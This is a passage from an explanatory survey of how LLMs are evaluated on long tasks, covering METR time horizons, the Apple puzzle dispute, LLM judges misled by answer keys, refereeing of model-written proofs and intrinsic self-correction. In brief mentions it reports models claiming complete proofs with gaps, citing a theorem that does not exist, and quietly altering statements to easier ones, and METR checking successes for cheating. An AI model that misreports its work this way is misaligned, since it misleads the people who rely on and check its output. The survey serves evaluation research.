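| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column comes from the compounding formula. GPT-5's lead is too large to be luck, but the order of Claude and Grok is unreliable because the researchers tested each frontier model on only 20 to 50 lists. With 20 lists, an observed rate of 80% is consistent with a true rate of about 56% to 94%. The vendors have since replaced all four models.

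Adding up words is an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for real long tasks. They also searched other researchers' notes on failed agent runs for early mistakes that led to repeated ones. They found this pattern in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). These figures are rough because deciding which step was the mistake is a matter of judgement.

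### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

A debate over how to interpret models' failures on long tasks partly motivated this work. In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer by adding pieces. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces swap places along a line in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. River Crossing is a version of the old puzzle about ferrying rival parties across a river in a small boat.

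The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. The models also wrote less reasoning near that size, although they had room for more. The Apple researchers took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

Critics replied that the test itself caused some of the failures. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, the full list would run to more than 300,000 tokens, several times what the models could write in one reply. Opus and Lawsen (2025), a response that lists the model Claude Opus as an author, reported that the same models could write a short program that printed the whole solution. The response also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, yet the test included such cases and counted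 them as failures for the models.

Both objections are sound, but neither covers Checkers Jumping, which always has a solution and needs only 195 moves with 13 pieces a side. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, retested this puzzle under stricter conditions. They asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh call that contained the winning strategy and the current position but no earlier moves. The model therefore didn't have to plan, couldn't run out of space and wasn't shown its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's o4-mini, at low reasoning effort, still solved only 14% of puzzles with 11 pieces a side and none with 12. So some of the collapse was a real failure to carry out a known plan.

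In Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move with up to 12 disks, and taking a vote among several attempts at each move can correct errors like that. In Checkers Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but once there were 12 pieces a side, o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time, so the wrong answer wins the vote on those moves. GPT-5.2 had the same problem at 15 pieces a side. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at 11 pieces a side, 16% at 12 and none at 13.

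This violates the assumption that every step has the same chance of success. Suppose that 194 of the 195 moves succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 40% of the time. The average accuracy is 99.6%, for which the formula gives a 45% chance of finishing, but the true chance is 33%. Voting would make the hard move nearly certain to fail, even though it would make the others nearly certain to succeed. A tester who reports only the average would miss the hard move. Different models also failed on largely different moves, so the difficulty doesn't depend only on the puzzle.

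Pushkin and Abbé got further by changing the harness. When several attempts at a move disagreed, they had the model play eight moves ahead from the current position and the one before it, then took a vote on the move in question. With this method o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at 13 pieces a side. GPT-5.2, also at low effort, solved every puzzle from 13 to 16 pieces and 80% at 17, which takes 323 moves. The point of collapse moved so far with a newer model and a different harness that it is hard to read as a fixed limit on reasoning. These results are also for models working without tools, whereas anyone who needed the moves would have the model write a program to generate them.

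### When whole runs go wrong

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls independent compounding a "useful null model", meaning a baseline to compare results with rather than an established law. One study it cites found warning signs in coding agents' records before the agents failed. Another found that failures cluster at one stage, after the agent has located the right code. Neither pattern fits a constant, independent risk of failure at every step.

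Chen and colleagues conclude that long runs tend to end either well or disastrously. Their evidence comes mostly from one benchmark, Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly connected to the context filling up. The two coding studies show only that failures aren't spread evenly.

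If runs do divide in this way, the formula can predict too low a success rate. For example, if half of a model's runs are perfect and the other half have 98% accuracy per step, the average accuracy is 99%, so the formula predicts a 50% success rate at 69 steps and 0.1% at 690. The actual rates would be 62% and 50%. Hard steps make the actual rate lower than predicted and differences between runs make it higher, so a tester has to measure success at several lengths instead of calculating it from short questions. Models may also correct some of their mistakes, which would raise the success rate further.

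### How METR measures a time horizon

Steps are easy to count in a puzzle but not in a task like fixing a program. METR's estimates of task length, called 50% time horizons, use human working time instead. The model's own working time is usually several times shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method it used until its November 2026 update. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and falls back on estimates for some tasks where it has no reliable timings. The model then attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on tokens and time, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

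probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which the fraction of successes is 1/2. The parameter b sets how steeply that fraction falls as tasks get longer.

In January 2026 METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time, going back to GPT-2, at 196 days, or less than fourfold growth a year. For the period since 2023 its estimate was about 131 days, or roughly sevenfold growth a year. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reported that skills relevant to AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to measure. Their update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

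The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were all faster or slower than typical by as much as individuals ordinarily differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

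The old tasks had also become too easy for the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and advised against taking the number literally. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, its horizon estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models and changed less for earlier ones.

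Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

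### Why a 50% horizon is a poor guide to dependable use

Few people would delegate work that has an even chance of coming back wrong, unless they could check it quickly. At higher success rates, the horizons are much shorter. In the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quoted METR's figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If errors occurred at a constant rate per minute, the 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes.

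Those two points fix the steepness of METR's curve at about 0.8. Extrapolating the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of roughly half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon, but they start from a far lower level.

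The 50% success rate also combines tasks the model always fails with tasks it fails only sometimes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave varying results on the rest. The horizon alone doesn't show which tasks the model can complete every time, and it doesn't replace pass^k.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and usually a program that can check the answer. The human times are for someone new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced colleague might be much faster. The November update added some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

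Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use models internally. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which required no conversion. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

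## Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

In most of the tests described so far, a run is a success if the final result is right, however the model got there. On the question about the 23:40 bus, a model might misread the departure time as 23:30, add an hour instead of fifty minutes, and still get the correct answer, 00:30, because the two mistakes cancel out. It could also have memorised 00:30 from its training data, or guessed it. None of these methods would be likely to work on a similar question with different times.

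To find out whether the argument holds, a tester can ask an expert or an LLM judge to read it or, in mathematics, require a formal proof that a computer program can check. Experts are slow and expensive. LLM judges are cheap but miss many errors. Formal proofs are the most reliable but cover only a small part of what people ask models to do.

### Finding the first false step

Zheng and colleagues (2024) built an early test of this kind, *ProcessBench*, from 3,400 worked solutions to mathematics problems. A model has to find the first wrong step in each solution or report that there is none.

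Yeadon and colleagues did something similar with physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write numbered solutions to 79 questions, producing 237 traces. They labelled the first step in each trace that made a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the model's own earlier reasoning. A false claim counted even if the model later corrected it or never used it. Dropping an approach or leaving out a derivation didn't count as an error.

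The final answer was wrong in 83 traces and correct in 154. Of the 154 traces with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained an error. In eight of these, the model either abandoned the line of thought containing the error or corrected it. In seven the error was in a side remark, and in seven it was a slip in the calculation that didn't change the answer. The other two answers were correct only by luck, because the argument for them failed. In one, the model had to say whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player puts a mute on the bridge. It answered "down" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is a different quantity, but the frequency falls too. Lucky answers may be more common on other tests, because Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder.

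People often disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the trace contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step. In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces, and a debate between two language models produced labels for all of them. When both methods identified a step, it was the same one about half the time. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which label came from which method, and these decisions determined 16 of the 24 cases where the answer was correct but the trace contained an error. The figure of 24 is therefore less certain than the count of wrong answers.

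### How an answer key misleads an LLM judge

Yeadon and colleagues then asked eight models to act as judges and find the errors. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the traces. The researchers scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty traces it flagged and the share of sound traces it passed. Random guessing would score 0.5. The judges averaged 0.637 without the answer key and 0.796 with it.

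The improvement came almost entirely from comparing final answers. With the key, the judges flagged 30 percentage points more of the traces with a wrong final answer. They flagged 8 points fewer of the traces with a correct answer and a hidden error (95% interval from 20 points fewer to 3 points more). So there is no evidence that the key helped them check the reasoning, even though they were warned in the prompt that a correct answer can follow a false step.

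A program that ignored the reasoning and only compared each final answer with the key would flag 83 of the 107 faulty traces and pass all 130 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy would be (0.776 + 1) / 2, or 0.888, which is higher than the judges' average.

Scores also varied widely between judges. Without the key, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.844 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.795, while the other six scored between 0.525 and 0.644. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 97% of the faulty traces, but only because it flagged almost every trace, including 92% of the sound ones. Even with the key, the judges correctly identified the first false step in only 38% of faulty traces on average, compared with 26% without it.

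In another experiment, seven of the judges received the same reasoning with a false key, which listed the trace's own wrong answer as the "known correct" one. The share of traces they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. The false key misled strong judges too: Fable 5 flagged 83% of the traces without a key and 19% with the false one. In 98 of the 177 cases where a judge had found the exact error without a key, the same judge passed the trace as sound when given the false key.

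A wrong answer key also made judges find errors that weren't there. When Yeadon and colleagues paired sound reasoning traces with a wrong answer, the judges' rate of flagging errors rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning instead of reporting that the answer didn't match. This could easily happen in ordinary grading because many answer keys are faulty.

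Anyone who grades with an LLM judge should therefore have it check the reasoning without the answer key, and compare the final answers separately. LLM judges are good at comparing answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports that on MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, the judge's verdicts on final answers were right for 99.65% of responses. The tester should also report how many reasoning errors the judge catches when the final answer is correct, and repeat some of the reasoning checks with a deliberately wrong key. If many verdicts change, the judge is relying on the key.

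### Marking olympiad proofs

A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so somebody has to read it. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experts marked models' solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), giving partial credit. On the original MathArena benchmark, described in *MathArena* (2025), models did much better on final answers than on proofs. The best models outperformed the top 1% of human participants in the competitions it covered, but no model reached 40% on the proofs of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

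Models soon became much better at proofs. MathArena had official juries mark models' entries in the 2025 Putnam and Miklós Schweitzer competitions. For the 2026 USAMO, it used three LLM judges, and people reviewed the marks. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, MathArena has since retired all its competition tests because they had become too easy and because of worries about contamination.

LLM judges still have trouble marking such proofs. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and planted errors in them, producing 48 flawed solutions. Two experts marked each solution from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark of each other 85% of the time. To compare markers, Ospanov and colleagues used quadratic weighted kappa:

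κ = 1 − (sum of w × O) / (sum of w × E)

For each pair of marks, O is how often the two markers gave that pair, E is how often they would give it by chance, and w is proportional to the square of the difference between the marks. A three-mark disagreement therefore counts nine times as much as a one-mark disagreement. The result is 1 if the markers agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no better than chance.

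Agreement between the experts was 0.76. No LLM judge reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. Some judges gave marks that were far too high. Kimi K2.5 gave about two marks too many on average, even after a majority vote over 16 attempts.

Changing the procedure helped some models. Ospanov and colleagues had the model argue for each possible mark and then rate how fair each argument was, spending more attempts on the marks that looked most promising. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.66. The test was small, with 48 solutions to six problems, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own mistakes.

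MathArena now has a test, BrokenArXiv, that avoids the marking problem by asking models to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the LLM judge only has to decide whether the model claimed one. A claimed proof scores 0, quietly changing the statement scores 1, admitting failure scores 2, and pointing out that the statement is false scores 3. A model that always admitted failure would get 66.7%. On the August questions, GPT-6 Astra didn't claim a false proof in any of its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and admitted in the other 91 that it couldn't prove it. This is good evidence that the model doesn't claim proofs it doesn't have, but the test doesn't show whether its proofs of true statements are sound.

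### Refereeing research proofs

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests models on research problems that its contributors have solved but not published. For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers themselves ran four systems on ten problems, with no human help during the runs. Thirty experts then refereed the solutions (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each solution had two or three referees, who saw it identified only by a random animal name.

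Referees could give one of four verdicts. A solution with a mathematical error could still get "minor revisions" if the referee was sure that a mathematician in the field could fix it without another review. "Major revisions" meant that the strategy might work but needed substantial repair. The organisers counted the top two verdicts as a pass.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
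|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil passed six problems and submitted nothing for a seventh because OpenAI's servers repeatedly returned errors. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the main model inside ProofCouncil, solved that problem by itself, so seven is a plausible score. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, also gave the best result as six or seven, and attributed the range to borderline verdicts. ProofCouncil's extra checking made its solutions somewhat better than ChatGPT's, at about 27 times the cost. Momus had technical faults during its run, so its result may understate what it can do.

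The rejected solutions show why somebody has to read the argument. One problem asked whether a certain random process can have more than one long-run equilibrium. It can't, and ProofCouncil proved this with a new approach that impressed the referees. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro reached the same conclusion and claimed a complete proof, but at the key point it treated a result as true everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", which leaves out exceptional cases. A marker who checked only the conclusion would have passed both. On another problem, ChatGPT cited a paper for a theorem that matched the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem.

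The referees noticed that solutions often covered the routine parts in great detail and hurried over the hardest step, so a long, careful-looking proof can be misleading. Some passing solutions also had serious faults in scholarship. One followed a published paper almost line by line in places without citing it, but its mathematics was correct and it got "minor revisions".

Ten problems are too few to show whether a system that passed six is better than one that passed five, and all the models date from May 2026 or earlier. First Proof has accepted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helps pay for its problems and referees but not its editors. Abouzaid told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

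### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A proof that passes has no gaps, however long or unreadable it is. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what the mathematician intended. In MathArena's ArXivLean test, someone experienced in Lean compares each statement with the paper it comes from, and a separate tool stops models from changing the statement to an easier one.

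The September results on MathArena show how much the ranking depends on what is being checked:

| Model | Final answers (ArXivMath) | False claims (BrokenArXiv) | Formal proofs (ArXivLean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 82.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7% | 49.7% | 39.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2% | 63.5% | 17.0% |

Gemini 4 Argon gave more correct final answers than Opus 5.5, but it did worse on false claims than a model that always gives up. Opus came first on the formal proofs in ArXivLean, but the test has only 53 questions and Opus led GPT-6.1 Sol by six, so its lead could be partly luck. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus may benefit from being better at coding. A low score can mean that a model lacks the mathematical knowledge or that it can't express the mathematics in Lean. The test also covers a limited range of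 mathematics, since the reviewer keeps only statements whose proofs can reasonably be written in Lean.

Computer checking becomes more important as models write more proofs. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

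First Proof's 30 referees took two days to read 39 solutions, or about one and a half days of expert time per solution. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days of expert time. The Xena Project (2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. For those, a mathematician mainly has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one. For the other 400 or so, someone has to read the proof itself. The three withdrawals show that the collection contained at least one mistake that people could find within a day, but they don't give an error rate for the rest.

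### Whether the trace produces the answer

A reader of a proof only needs to know whether it is correct, not how the model found it. But testers also read traces to learn how a model reached its answer, and that works only if the trace reflects the reasoning that produced the answer.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this with questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps. They changed one step in the model's trace, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. In the bus example, they might change the departure time from 23:40 to 23:10. The model might ignore the change and still answer 00:30, which they call bypass. It might instead point out the mistake and fix it, or follow the mistake and answer 00:00.

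The main model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, ignored the change in 45% of the 21,238 continuations, corrected it in 27% and followed it to a wrong answer in 28%. It followed the change to a wrong answer more often on harder tests. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), where Gemma's ordinary accuracy was 87%, MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), where it was 75%, and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning puzzles), where it was 58%.

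| Model | Followed the error on GSM8K | On MMLU | On BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

On easy questions, Gemma usually reached the right answer whatever the trace contained. On hard ones, its answer depended much more on the trace. DeepSeek's model, which learned from a model trained to reason, followed fewer errors and didn't show the same steady rise in dependence as questions got harder.

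The comparison between tests isn't quite fair, because Jia and Mu changed numbers on GSM8K but inserted false statements on the other two. They therefore ran more combinations on Gemma. Changing numbers led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. With false statements, the rates were 6.5% and 18.6%. Both kinds of error caused more wrong answers on the harder task. Gemma also followed errors more often when they were placed early in the trace (33.5%) than when they were placed late (22.5%).

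The split between ignoring and correcting an error is much less reliable. An LLM judge sorted these cases, and among continuations that ended correctly, changing its instructions moved the share counted as ignoring the error from 4% to 89%. Models can also correct a mistake without writing that they did. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed every time on which ones had followed the error. On a random sample, they put the rate of following the error at 24% for BIG-Bench Hard, well below the 44% from the automatic labels but still above MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

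So an error in a trace doesn't always make the answer doubtful, and the model may not have used the trace even if it has no errors. On easy questions, a judge that reads the trace may be checking text that had little influence on the answer. The experiment doesn't show what happens inside the models, and all three have at most nine billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

Outside testers may not see the full trace of a commercial model. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) note in *When the Chain Breaks* that products such as ChatGPT often summarise or hide the intermediate steps. When they showed nine experienced users a full trace containing errors, many found it too long and repetitive to follow, and several couldn't connect the conclusions to the premises.

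## Correcting mistakes in its own reasoning

Suppose a model calculates that a bus leaving at 23:40 for a 50-minute trip arrives at 00:20, then checks its answer. It has to notice that something is wrong, find the faulty addition, and change 00:20 to 00:30 without introducing new errors. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when nothing outside the model signals the mistake. Recovering after a tool returns an error is a different skill.

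### Noticing, locating and repairing

Noticing a mistake, locating it and repairing it each need a separate test. To test noticing, a tester shows the model a mixture of sound and faulty solutions and asks only whether each contains a mistake. To test locating, the tester asks for the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench. To test repair, the tester tells the model which step is wrong, but not how to fix it, and lets the model continue from there.

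In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested models' ability to find mistakes separately from their ability to fix them. The models of the time did poorly at finding mistakes in worked solutions to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. When given the location of a mistake, they could often fix it.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured all three parts of self-correction on older models. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of errors and a Claude model only 10%. Yet when asked to review their own answers, both corrected their mistakes at least 1.6 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. So a model may replace a wrong answer without identifying it as wrong. The comparison also puts the stronger model at a disadvantage, because each model corrected its own mistakes, and the few mistakes a strong model makes tend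 to be difficult ones.

### Counting answers before and after a review

The basic way to measure self-correction is to tabulate a model's answers before and after it reviews them. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the tester then asks it to review every answer.

| | Right after review | Wrong after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Wrong before review | 9 | 21 | 30 |
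| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The score rises by 3 points because 9 answers change from wrong to right and 6 change from right to wrong. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 61% of the time. The result is therefore very weak evidence that reviewing helps.

The model repaired 30% of its wrong answers (r) and spoiled 8.6% of its right ones (s). If a is the accuracy before the review, then:

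change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × s

With the same two rates, a model that starts at 90% would repair 3 answers in 100 and spoil about 8, so its accuracy would fall by about 5 points. For the review to break even, r has to be 2.3 times s at 70% accuracy and nine times s at 90%. A review that helps a weak model can therefore harm a strong one, unless the strong model is also much less likely to spoil right answers.

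Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues published these counts for five models or model families in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). Their tests included logic puzzles in which the model has to set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. All figures below are shares of the whole test.

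| Model and test | Right before | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, logic puzzles | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

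Reviewing its answers changed Haiku's score on the BBEH multiple-choice questions by half a point, although 26% of the answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On the logic puzzles, Haiku corrected most of its mistakes and didn't change any right answers to wrong ones. Across the BBEH tasks, reviewing helped more where answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65), although the ratings of how easy each task was to check came from two LLM judges.

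In the word game Codenames, Haiku changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. It was giving new clues while hardly reviewing the first ones.

### Is it the review that helps?

The wording of the request can cause some of the changes in a model's answers. "Find the mistake in your answer" implies that there is one, which encourages the model to change right answers as well as wrong ones. A neutral request, such as "Reconsider the question and give your final answer", doesn't imply a mistake. The tester should send it after every answer.

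Sending it only after wrong answers would reveal which answers were wrong. In the example above, the six right answers would then stay unchanged and the score would rise to 79 instead of 73. In practice, nobody knows beforehand which answers are wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models without outside feedback struggled to correct their reasoning and sometimes did worse after trying. Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the right answer to decide when the model should stop revising.

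Reviewing an answer also uses computing that could go to fresh attempts. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested this trade-off with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. One method was Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times, making seven calls in all. Mirzaei counted the tokens each method generated, then used the same number for independent attempts and took the most common answer.

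No method reliably beat these repeated attempts. Models that inspected their own work did worse than repeated attempts in all 18 comparisons, and ten of the differences were statistically significant. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and another rewriting method still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower.

Mirzaei also had each model choose the best of its eight attempts and compared that choice with the most common answer among the eight. For the smallest model, the most common answer scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on the two benchmarks. For the largest, it scored 2.0 and 1.3 points higher, differences that could be due to chance. Models larger than those Mirzaei tested may therefore judge their own work well enough to gain from it.

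Another method, Reflexion, lets the model decide whether to try again. The smallest model judged itself correct on every question, so it never tried again. A tester who looked only at the final score would have attributed the result to retries that never took place.

Stav and colleagues asked the model to review every answer, so the request didn't reveal which answers were wrong. But they didn't compare the reviewed answers with fresh attempts that used the same amount of compute. Some of the gains may come from the second attempt rather than from checking.

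### The same error in the model's words or the user's

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes these causes by placing the same error in two different positions. For example, if the question is 1 + 1, one version of the test puts "The answer is 3" in the user's message. In the other, the test harness writes those words at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. A model that reaches 2 in the first version but not in the second clearly has the knowledge to correct the error but doesn't use it when the error is in its own reply.

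Tsui measured the difference with this formula:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 90% of the time when the error is the user's and 30% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 30/90, or 67%. A blind spot of 0 means the model does equally well in both cases, and a negative one means it does better with its own errors.

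The test has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with real mistakes from solutions that models had written earlier. Tsui ran it on 14 open models without reasoning training and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

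| Questions | Error in model's output | Same, followed by "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. It did worst on trivial questions, where it reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's but 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own output. A lack of knowledge does not easily explain this difference.

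Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training examples, which show polished answers and rarely show anyone changing their mind. In most of the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of these reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%, which supports the explanation, at least for that model.

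Every question in this test contains an error, so the results can't show how many right answers "Wait" would spoil.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found a similar effect when they counted how often a model explicitly rejected a false claim such as 5 × 16 = 96. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 53% of 30 problems when the claim was in its own reasoning and in 93% when the harness repeated it as a user's message. For GPT-4o the figures were 40% and 90%. Part of the difference may come from the repetition, because the model saw the claim only once when it was in its own reasoning. In a further test on Qwen2.5-72B, some of the improvement came from setting the claim apart with brackets or tags, even when nothing indicated who had made it. The models also often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, so counting only explicit rejections can understate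 how well they handle errors.

### What reasoning models changed

Training models to reason at length before answering has made self-correction much more common. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, counted solutions in which a model took a wrong path, corrected itself and reached the right answer. They found 10 to 44 such solutions for each ordinary model and 622 to 755 for each of four reasoning models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. In Tsui's test, the blind spots of reasoning models were small or negative. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeated the error-finding test of Tyen and colleagues on reasoning models and found signs that these models had begun to identify their own errors.

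Kim and colleagues found that 22% to 35% of the reasoning models' successful corrections began without any visible error. But when these models flagged a step as possibly wrong for no visible reason, their reasoning had gone wrong only about a quarter of the time.

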